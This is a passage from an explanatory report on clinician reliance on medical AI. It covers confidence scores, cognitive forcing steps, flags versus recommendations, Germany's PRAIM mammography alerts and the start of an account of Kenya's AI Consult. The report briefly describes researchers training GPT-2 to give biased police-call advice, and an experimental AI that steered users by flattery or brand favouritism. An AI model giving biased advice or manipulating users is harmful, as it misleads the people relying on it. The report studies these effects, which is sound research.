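| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The histogram made pharmacists more resistant to bad advice of both kinds, but less willing to accept good advice that the pills were right. The bottom row of the table depends on the mix of cases. Lester and colleagues lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would meet enough errors. In a real pharmacy, the AI would correctly say the pills were right in nearly every check, and this is where the histogram did worst. But the harm there is mostly an unnecessary second look, which is less serious than a patient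 taking the wrong pills because a pharmacist accepted them.

The evidence for that last, most important benefit is limited. Each pharmacist saw only two vials where the AI approved the wrong pills, so each group made 30 decisions about such vials. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is two correct decisions (25 versus 23).

Clinicians don't always heed a low confidence score. In the 2023 knee study, the AI's answers came with a confidence figure based on how often similar answers had been right, and a colour to draw attention to it. The researchers warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence answers, but the AI misled them most often in a range where the displayed confidence was 25%. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an uncertainty score beside each prediction, and in 12 of 30 responses they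 agreed with a prediction that was wrong. The study had no comparison without the scores, so the scores may still have helped.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 radiologists, oncologists and other clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased the clinicians' trust and led them to rely on the AI too much, which reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the AI. Everyone went through the stages of the experiment in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. Some overreliance is likely even with perfect calibration, because clinicians have the least reason to look for errors in high-confidence answers, yet one in 20 answers shown with 95% confidence would still be wrong.

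Greater trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a confidence display works. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal MRI scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and took about 39 seconds per review instead of 45. Higher trust and faster reviews are improvements only if the outlines were good.

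None of these medical studies compared hiding a doubtful answer with showing it alongside a warning. The wildlife experiment did compare them, by showing some photographs with both the deferral notice and the AI's prediction, and participants did better with the notice alone. But Bondi and colleagues had chosen photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time, so its prediction gave people no useful information. Hiding a prediction that is right 70% or 80% of the time would withhold more useful information, and showing a confidence score may then be better.

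## Forced friction: making clinicians stop and think before accepting advice

A low confidence score warns the clinician that an answer is doubtful, but the clinician can still accept it with one click. Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, intuitive judgment and makes the clinician reason about the case. The term comes from medicine, where Pat Croskerry wrote about cognitive forcing strategies for clinical decisions in 2003. Checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" are older examples. Teaching people about bias beforehand doesn't count, because they still have to remember the lesson when they need it.

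With AI, the step usually takes one of four forms:

- The clinician commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise, like the physicians in the Everett trial who used AI as a second opinion.
- The clinician waits while the software holds back the AI's answer, in the hope that a view of the case will form in the meantime.
- The clinician has to request the advice, which stays hidden until then.
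- The clinician has to give a reason, or answer a question about the advice, before going on.

### An experiment with meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead decide whether to follow it from a general impression of how good the AI is. If so, an explanation may only strengthen that impression.

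In one experiment, 199 people from an online work site saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave its reasons. It was right for 75% of the meals, and for the rest it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Participants saw the suggestion at once in some arrangements, while in others they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

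| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and best replacement both right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Ingredient and best replacement both right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to stop and think more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop caused by the bad advice. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly.

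Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw the suggestion at once, and in about 67% with a forcing step. That five-point loss is based on rounded figures and could be chance, but it fits what happened with the veterinary radiologists who read first and then rejected good advice.

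Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but, on average, didn't trust them significantly less or find the task harder. When the AI was wrong, though, people did worse with the designs they trusted and liked more, so a hospital that chose a design by staff preference might pick the less safe one.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who score high on it, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. The low scorers' gain could be chance, but a significant gain in one group and not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. On the easier measure, finding the right ingredient, both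 groups gained about the same (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The groups differed more clearly in attitude. High scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain ones, while low scorers didn't mind them.

### Biased advice about psychiatric emergencies

Forcing did worse in an experiment on a decision closer to medicine. In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, Scientific Reports, 2026), 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026).

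The kind of error may explain why forcing people to stop and think helped with meals and not here. Someone who looks at the plate again can see the rice that the AI missed. A biased recommendation about violence may not look wrong, because bias is a pattern across many cases. Suppose an AI recommends calling the police for 60 of every 100 Black men in crisis and 40 of every 100 white men with the same histories. A person handling one of those 60 cases can't tell whether it is among the 20 extra ones, and thirty more seconds of thought about that patient won't help, because the evidence is in how the AI treats other patients.

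Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A forcing step gets people to make an effort, but it can't make the answer easier to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, two tasks with answers that are fairly easy to check. The partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing people the complete solution worked even better, so the gain may have come from having something to check against rather than from the extra work.

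A simpler explanation for the low scorers' results may be that people who dislike effortful thinking can wait out a delay or type an answer without considering the case further. If so, forcing would be least useful to the people who most need it, though the meal experiment only partly supports this.

### When physicians check the evidence themselves

A forced step can also draw clinicians' attention to something that makes a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians had to answer each question before seeing anything from the AI. They then saw the AI's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The instructions, repeated above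 every rating, were to judge this support separately from whether they thought the AI was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When they disagreed with the AI, their response depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
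| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the citations was sensible, because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported its answer, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But it also led physicians to give up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one.

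Every physician in this study answered first and rated the sources, so the study can't show whether either step helped. It does show that physicians who do both can still be persuaded to give up a right answer. It can't establish that the citations changed their minds, because a physician who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it in the source.

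In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, committing to a plan and rationale first did protect trainee teachers, mainly when the AI was wrong. Writing these down may have given them something to compare with the recommendation. If so, the quality of the first answer matters. A physician who types "pneumonia?" just to get past the screen would have little to compare with the AI's answer.

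### Flags instead of recommendations

A designer can also change what the AI tells people without changing the number of clicks. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tried this on a decision much like the one in the Vejandla experiment. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion between participants, so the same story might be about a Caucasian man for one person and an African-American man for another.

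One group had no AI. The rest had advice from a language model, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training GPT-2, an early model, to do this took only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help." Others saw a descriptive flag, which stated that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, or no flag if the model favoured medical help.

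Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for Caucasian men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The other participants responded similarly, so clinical experience did not appear to protect against the bias. With the biased flags, neither clinicians nor the other participants showed a significant disparity.

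The next table shows how strongly the AI's advice affected people's decisions. An odds ratio of 1 means people were no more likely to call the police when the AI favoured it.

| | Recommendation, unbiased AI | Recommendation, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Others | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Adam and colleagues argue that flags leave people enough room to use their own judgment, but the figures are also consistent with people mostly ignoring the flags. Flags had no detectable effect on non-clinicians, whether or not the AI was biased. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags to some extent and not the biased ones, but this is weak evidence of judgment because the two confidence intervals overlap (1.04 to 2.38 for unbiased flags and 0.57 to 1.33 for biased ones). The unbiased model's flags also influenced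 clinicians less than its recommendations did, so the change of wording weakened the effect of good advice too.

Weak advice is acceptable when people decide well alone, as these participants apparently did, at least in treating the groups equally. (The experiment measured disparities, not whether each call to the police was justified.) It is a serious drawback in an AI that finds cancers radiologists miss. A design that shows nothing when the AI detects no danger also raises the problem from the experiment on withheld advice, where clinicians may have taken silence about a condition to mean that the patient didn't have it.

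Still, a flag takes no extra time and annoys nobody, and the clinician has to decide what to do about a "risk of violence". Nobody has yet directly compared flags and forcing steps on the same biased advice, which would be a useful experiment.

### A checklist that added eleven seconds

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW on doctors in a randomised trial that did not involve AI. The checklist's questions were whether the doctor was sure, what was missing from the picture, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. O'Sullivan and Schofield wrote ten cases to trigger particular biases. One group of doctors had to complete the checklist on screen after each case, while the other group solved the cases without it.

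The checklist didn't help. Doctors who used it got 2.8 cases right on average, and those who didn't got 3.1. Each group had only 37 people, far fewer than planned, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more. O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for a gain of about one case in ten, which this result makes unlikely.

This may be because doctors spent too little time on the checklist. The checklist group took 1,472 seconds in total and the other group 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds per case that could be due to chance. Considering four searching questions properly would take longer. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspected that doctors had simply clicked through to the next case.

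The researchers had also interviewed 20 doctors and students who talked through the cases aloud, most of them with the checklist. Those who used it liked it and sometimes went back and reframed the problem. Their plans for the patient became safer even when the diagnosis didn't improve, a benefit the trial would have missed because it counted only correct answers. An interviewer may also be better than a checklist at making people stop and think, since it is harder to skip a step when someone is listening.

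The trial had a drop-out rate of 74.6%, and many volunteers left after one or two cases. Hospital staff can't leave so easily, but they can find ways around a step they resent. Buçinca and colleagues expect that users will resist forcing designs and that hospitals and other buyers may prefer simpler ones.

A 30-second wait on each of 60 results also takes half an hour out of a clinician's day. Committing to a full written answer takes longer, but a clinician who would have worked out an answer anyway loses only the time needed to record it.

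Requiring a written response may even weaken a warning that works without one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without any warnings, people went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either other figure. The groups were too small, at about 30 people each, to show that the written response did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

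### Forcing only the doubtful cases

Buçinca and colleagues suggested in 2021 that software should use its strongest forcing steps in only a small fraction of cases, where they are likely to improve the decision. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of where that would be. Forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost perhaps five when it was right. If *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong about a case, then

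benefit of forcing = 19*p* − 5(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is positive when *p* is above about 21%. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and its confidence scores are used to pick out 100 doubtful cases that include 30 of those errors. At these rates, forcing on all 1,000 cases would lead to about 38 fewer correct decisions, while forcing on only the 100 doubtful cases would lead to about two more correct decisions. With a 30-second wait per case, the waiting would take 50 minutes instead of more than eight hours. A gain of two is small, and the rates come from people looking at photographs of food. If missing an AI error is much worse than rejecting a good answer, as with a missed cancer, forcing is worthwhile at a lower *p*.

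The software could also adapt to the person. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, built a system that chooses the kind of help for each decision. They first collected data from 142 people who were prescribing exercise for fictional clients, while the software picked at random among four kinds of help, including advice on request and an explanation with no recommendation. A reinforcement learning program (one that learns by trial which actions earn the most reward) then used these data to work out which kind of help to give, based on factors such as how certain the AI was, how much the person seemed to know and the person's need for cognition. The reward was either accuracy on the task or accuracy later without AI.

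In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version that aimed for accuracy beat every fixed form of help and help chosen at random. People using it also did better than either they or the AI did alone. The version that aimed for learning taught more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only to people low in need for cognition.

The data also showed a weakness in giving advice only on request. People low in need for cognition seldom asked for it, while high scorers were more than twice as likely to. This protects low scorers from wrong answers, but it also means they miss correct ones. An adaptive system would do better to give low scorers a different kind of help.

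Hospital staff might object to a personality questionnaire that determines how much their software slows them down. A system could infer much the same thing from behaviour, such as how often a clinician accepts advice within a second or two, but it would need data from many decisions with known outcomes. It would also have to predict the AI's errors, the difficulty that limited selective prediction. Mistakes would do less harm here, though, because an unnecessary pause wastes half a minute, whereas selective prediction can deprive the clinician of good advice.

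### Measuring what repetition does

Each person in the meal experiment saw a design 13 times, and the doctors in the checklist trial saw ten cases. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see more cases than that in a morning. A pause that makes people think on the tenth case may no longer do so by the thousandth. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people stop heeding computer security warnings as they get used to them, and that varying a warning's appearance slows this down.

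Trials rarely look for such changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them medical. Only 51 took any account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start late and some stop early. They designed it to test the AI itself, but it would also work for a forcing step. In the invented example below, everyone has the AI and only the forcing step varies.

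| Group | Weeks 1 and 2 | Week 3 | Accuracy in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Forcing | Forcing | 79% |
| Late start | No forcing | Forcing | 86% |
| Early stop | Forcing | No forcing | 82% |
| Never | No forcing | No forcing | 80% |

The late starters do six points better than the group that never had the step. This is the immediate effect, and the only one that a single-session experiment can measure. The people who have had the step all along do seven points worse than the late starters, which is the habituation effect. Adding the two gives the overall effect:

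overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 6 − 7 = −1 point

A short experiment would have supported adding a forcing step that makes decisions slightly worse within three weeks. The early-stop group's results show the effect that remains after the step is removed, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. Here it is a gain of two points, as if people had kept the habit of thinking first. If AI assistance replaced the forcing step, the same comparison would detect deskilling.

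A common cheaper design assigns the tool at random to some of a clinician's cases. But a clinician who has to justify half of the day's decisions may become more careful with the other half, and the comparison would then understate the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design also gives biased results if people gradually become complacent, grow tired of alerts or learn when to trust the AI. Their own design needs more clinicians to measure the overall effect equally well, because it spreads them over more groups. It also assumes that the AI doesn't change during the trial, which may be hard to arrange with commercial language models.

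A hospital that already uses a forcing step can get some evidence of whether it works, without running a trial, by recording how long clinicians spend on it. If the median time for writing a justification falls from 20 seconds to 3 over a few months, and the justifications become identical, clinicians are probably completing the step without thinking.

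## Germany's mammography safety net: an alert after the radiologist has decided

A safety net interrupts clinicians only when they disagree with the AI, whereas a forcing step on every case takes time even when the two would have agreed. Some German breast screening sites use software that alerts a radiologist only after they have called a scan normal, if the AI rates it highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the software's use at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

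### Two readers and a conference

Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. In double reading, two radiologists independently examine the four X-ray images, two of each breast, for anything suspicious. If neither finds anything, the woman's next appointment is in two years. If either does, the case goes to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a head radiologist decide whether to recall her for more tests, such as ultrasound or MRI. A biopsy follows if the finding still looks suspicious.

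Of every 1,000 women in PRAIM, about 118 had a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have cancer. Nearly two-thirds of the women whose cases went to a conference were not recalled. Accepting an alert is therefore a fairly low-stakes decision for a radiologist, because it leads to a discussion among colleagues and not necessarily to a biopsy.

### A tag and an alert

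The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, scores each woman's scan from 0 (not at all suspicious) to 1 (highly suspicious) and uses the score in two ways.

The software tags scans with low scores, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and the tag is visible before anyone opens the images. For the most suspicious 1.5% or so, the software prepares an alert, but the radiologist first reads the scan without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist calls the scan normal, the alert appears with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist can change the decision or keep it. The remaining scans, about 40%, get neither a tag nor an alert, so this is also a form of selective prediction.

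Vara tested an earlier version of the design on 24,501 past mammograms. In that version, the AI's confident assessments were final and radiologists read only the other scans. In PRAIM, radiologists read every scan.

The alert comes after the radiologist has read the scan almost independently of the AI. The read isn't fully independent because a radiologist who opens an untagged scan in Vara's viewer already knows that the AI hasn't cleared it, and cancer was more than twice as common among untagged scans as among all scans.

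### What became of 3,959 alerts

Radiologists could read each scan in Vara's viewer or in their usual software. Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her readers used Vara's viewer, and in the control group if neither did. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one reader used it.

| AI group | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | – |
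| Alert triggered (the score passed the threshold) | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

The software did not show 1,726 of the alerts because the radiologists using it had already called those scans suspicious. Radiologists rejected 1,156 (52%) of the alerts they saw. The conference then dismissed about half of the cases in which radiologists had accepted the alert.

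The 204 cancers were 12% of the 1,679 found in the AI group. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, a good yield for a medical alert. Radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on scans with an alert and 30 seconds on scans with neither an alert nor a tag. The alerts were rare, at about one for every 117 women.

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That claim is probably a little too strong. According to the notes to their public dataset, an alert counts as accepted if any of a scan's two or three readers accepted it. Another reader may have flagged the same scan without help, and one flag is enough to send it to a conference. So the alerts led to at most 204 extra detections.

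### The rejected alerts

Nobody has reported how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer. The number of cancers involved is

1,156 × share of rejected alerts that were right

If the share is 1%, there were about 12 such cancers, and if it is 10%, about 116. Among the accepted alerts it was 19%. (Not all of these cancers would have gone undetected, since the other reader could still have sent the woman to a conference.)

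Many of the rejections must have been correct, because most women with high AI scores don't have cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence on screening mammograms*, a Norwegian review, drew on 129,385 examinations and looked at scans that an AI had scored in the top 5%. The top 5% contained about 6,500 scans, but the women in the full set had only 947 cancers, including those found between screenings. Even if every cancer had been in the top 5%, about 85% of those high scores would have been false alarms. Vara's threshold is stricter, so its false alarm rate should be lower.

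A hospital could also stop individual radiologists from rejecting alerts. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this at another German screening unit with a different program, Transpara. Two radiologists read 15,356 women's mammograms without seeing the AI's scores, and every scan with the AI's top score went to the conference whatever they had decided. This found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, raising the number of cancers found by 9.5%. Conference cases also rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls from 689 to 838.

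Finding each extra cancer therefore took about 86 conference discussions and 15 recalls. In PRAIM, there were about five accepted alerts and fewer than three recalls for each cancer found through an alert. Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold, since Transpara gave its top score to 8% of scans. Also, some of PRAIM's 204 cancers might have been found without the alert, whereas Lehnen's ten were certainly additional. But letting a radiologist look again before calling a conference presumably avoids a lot of discussion, though some alerts are wrongly rejected.

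### More cancers, about the same number of recalls

These are the rates after Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two groups.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Relative difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |
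| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| Biopsies | 10.4 | 9.6 | +8.2% (−0.4% to +17.6%) |

Screening found one extra cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group, with no increase in recalls. The alerts could account for most of the increase in detection, since 204 cancers among 260,739 women is about 0.8 per 1,000.

More than half of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some DCIS becomes invasive cancer and some never would, so finding more of it can save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment (overdiagnosis). The gain in invasive cancers alone could be due to chance. Of the 204 cancers found after an accepted alert, 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS.

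### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing their software. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in another during a conference. This habit added easy scans to the AI group and left more of the cancers in the control group.

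The raw counts show the effect.

| Cancers found | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 20 of 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 of 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) |
| Not tagged | 1,659 of 105,848 (15.7 per 1,000) | 1,177 of 93,915 (12.5 per 1,000) |
| All | 1,679 of 260,739 (6.4 per 1,000) | 1,202 of 201,079 (6.0 per 1,000) |

The overall rates look similar only because 59% of the AI group's scans were tagged, compared with 53% of the control group's. If both groups had the same mix of tagged and untagged scans as the whole study, the rates would be about 6.9 and 5.6.

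Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit from radiologists during the study and changed their analysis plan to use overlap weighting. They estimated the probability *p* that a scan would be read with AI, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They then weighted each scan in the AI group by 1 − *p* and each scan in the control group by *p*.

Suppose two radiologists used Vara's viewer for 80 of 100 tagged scans and 40 of 100 untagged ones. The tagged scans count as 80 × 0.2 = 16 in the AI group and 20 × 0.8 = 16 in the control group. The untagged ones count as 40 × 0.6 = 24 and 60 × 0.4 = 24, so both groups have the same mix of tagged and untagged scans. Radiologists who nearly always or nearly never used the AI count for little, because they offer almost nothing to compare.

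The finding on cancers looks fairly solid, since correcting for the tag alone gives much the same result. The finding on recalls depends more on the statistical model. The AI group's raw recall rate was higher (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4), and correcting for the tag alone widens the gap to about 47 against 36. The gap disappears only when comparing scans read by the same radiologists. Apparently, the radiologists who used the AI most also recalled more women without it. That is plausible, because radiologists differ a lot in how readily they recall women, but it is a large correction.

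Several checks support the adjusted results. The gain in cancer detection remained 17.6% after further adjustment for age, breast density, screening round and supervision. When Eisemann and colleagues substituted a placebo for the AI in their analysis, the apparent effect was 0.8%, close to the zero they expected. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, and such a test is unlikely to reveal unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer.

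The groups may also have differed in how suspicious their scans were. Among the untagged scans, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group. If radiologists tended to read the most suspicious scans in Vara's viewer, the AI group had more cancers to find. But the gap may only reflect differences between sites or radiologists, which the weighting corrects for. The dataset is public, so anyone could check by adding the alert threshold to the model.

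Radiologists also found fewer grade 3 invasive cancers, the most aggressive kind, in the AI group (0.6 per 1,000, against 0.8). The software can't change how many women have cancer, so the radiologists may have missed some, or the two groups may have differed slightly. The difference could also be chance, because the study compared many types of cancer.

Vara, the software's maker, had a stake in the outcome. The University of Lübeck's *PRAIM* project description lists the company as a joint organiser, the data came from its quality assurance database, and its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, is the paper's second author. A trial that randomly assigned use of the viewer would settle most of these doubts.

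### Sixteen seconds under a "normal" tag

The alert appears only after the radiologist has decided, but the "normal" tag appears beforehand and could discourage a careful look. Vara's viewer also offers a list of only the tagged scans, so that radiologists can read them quickly one after another. This is close to the worst case for vigilance. About one scan in 100 had cancer even in the Evans experiment on rare cancers, while radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found cancer in only about one tagged scan in 7,700. At that rate, someone who read 10,000 tagged scans a year would find one or two cancers.

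Radiologists read the tagged scans in a median of 16 seconds, about half the median for scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The averages were longer (39 seconds for tagged scans and 67 for all others), so some tagged scans took much longer to read. Reading times alone can't show that radiologists were careless, because the AI tags the scans that look most clearly normal, which radiologists would probably read quickly anyway. Eisemann and colleagues also couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

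The number of cancers found is better evidence. The AI group found 20 cancers among its tagged scans, while the control group's rate would have produced about 36. That difference is at the edge of what chance could produce. It may also come from radiologists who noticed something on a tagged scan and switched to their usual software to report it, which would have moved the cancer into the control group. Radiologists sent 5.2% of tagged scans to a conference in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group, so they were not simply approving the tagged scans without scrutiny.

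So radiologists may have missed some cancers because of the tag, but probably no more than about 16, while they found as many as 204 through the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may also help, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

### If nobody read the tagged scans

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every tagged scan in the AI group had gone straight to a final result of "normal". The 20 cancers would have gone undetected, and no tagged scan would have led to a recall.

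| Per 1,000 women, adjusted | AI group, everything read | AI group, tagged scans unread | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Consensus conferences | 112.7 | 89.5 | 111.1 |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 32.6 | 38.3 |

Radiologists would read 56.7% fewer scans, and the programme would still find 16.7% more cancers than without AI. The loss is too small to show in the rounded figures. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with tagged scans to find those 20 cancers, so about 99% of the recalls were false alarms. If each scan had two reads of average length, radiologists spent about 168 hours reading tagged scans for each cancer they found.

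Vara's *PRAIM*, the company's account of the study, calls the result "a practical path forward" for programmes short of radiologists. Alexander Katalinic, the study's senior author, was more cautious in Inside Precision Medicine, suggesting that AI could replace at least one of the two readers, but perhaps only for tagged scans. Using a single human reader would halve the work on those scans and still give someone a chance to catch the AI's mistakes.

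The scenario compares favourably largely because the alerts find more cancers than are missed by leaving some scans unread. But a programme could use the alerts and still have radiologists read every scan. Compared with the scenario, that would find 20 more cancers but cause about 1,900 more false alarms and take thousands more hours of radiologists' time. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as before. They might do better, since cancer would be more than twice as common among those scans, or they might recall women too readily.

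The types of cancer that go unread also matter. In the Lehnen study, radiologists found all 13 cancers that Transpara gave less than its top score. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and one of those scored only 2 out of 10. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. These numbers are small, and Vara's software may behave differently, but an AI that is better at finding slow-growing cancers is poorly suited to working alone.

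German practice is already moving in this direction. A German guideline quoted in DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte* says that using AI as a substitute could reduce the work of double reading while producing results at least as good. In QuaMaDi, a separate German mammography programme, AI has been allowed to do the second read since July 2025, according to the health insurer AOK (2025).

### Cancers that appear between screenings

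An interval cancer is one found between a clear screening result and the next screening. If the extra cancers found with AI would have grown, interval cancers should fall over the following two years, but if the extra cancers are mostly harmless, the interval rate will barely change. PRAIM's main results don't include this outcome, because Eisemann and colleagues required only 200 days of follow-up.

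They promised an analysis after two to three years. The last women in the study were due for their next mammogram in early 2025, but no interval-cancer results from PRAIM appear to be available as of early December 2026. (The randomised Swedish trial of a different AI design has reported them, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be chance, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*.)

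Finding more cancers at screening doesn't guarantee a clear benefit later. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 3D mammography with nearly 100,000 women in the same German programme. The 3D scans found more cancers at screening, and the rate of cancers between screenings was 24% lower, but that reduction wasn't statistically significant.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 of the women (31%). An alert might have helped radiologists catch some of those 37 cancers at screening. In the other 82 cases, a radiologist who looked again after an alert would probably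 still have seen nothing and rejected the alert, even if the AI was right.

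## Kenya: an AI that checks the clinician's work during the visit

At Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks the clinician's work at several points while the patient is still there. In Germany's mammography safety net, the alert appears only once, after the radiologist has read the whole scan. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, plus a supervised year, and then diagnose and prescribe without a physician beside them.

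### Green, yellow and red

The clinical officer sees the patient and types notes into the electronic record. Whenever the officer moves on from one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines), the software sends GPT-4o everything written so far and a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

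- Green is a checkmark, and the officer doesn't have to do anything.
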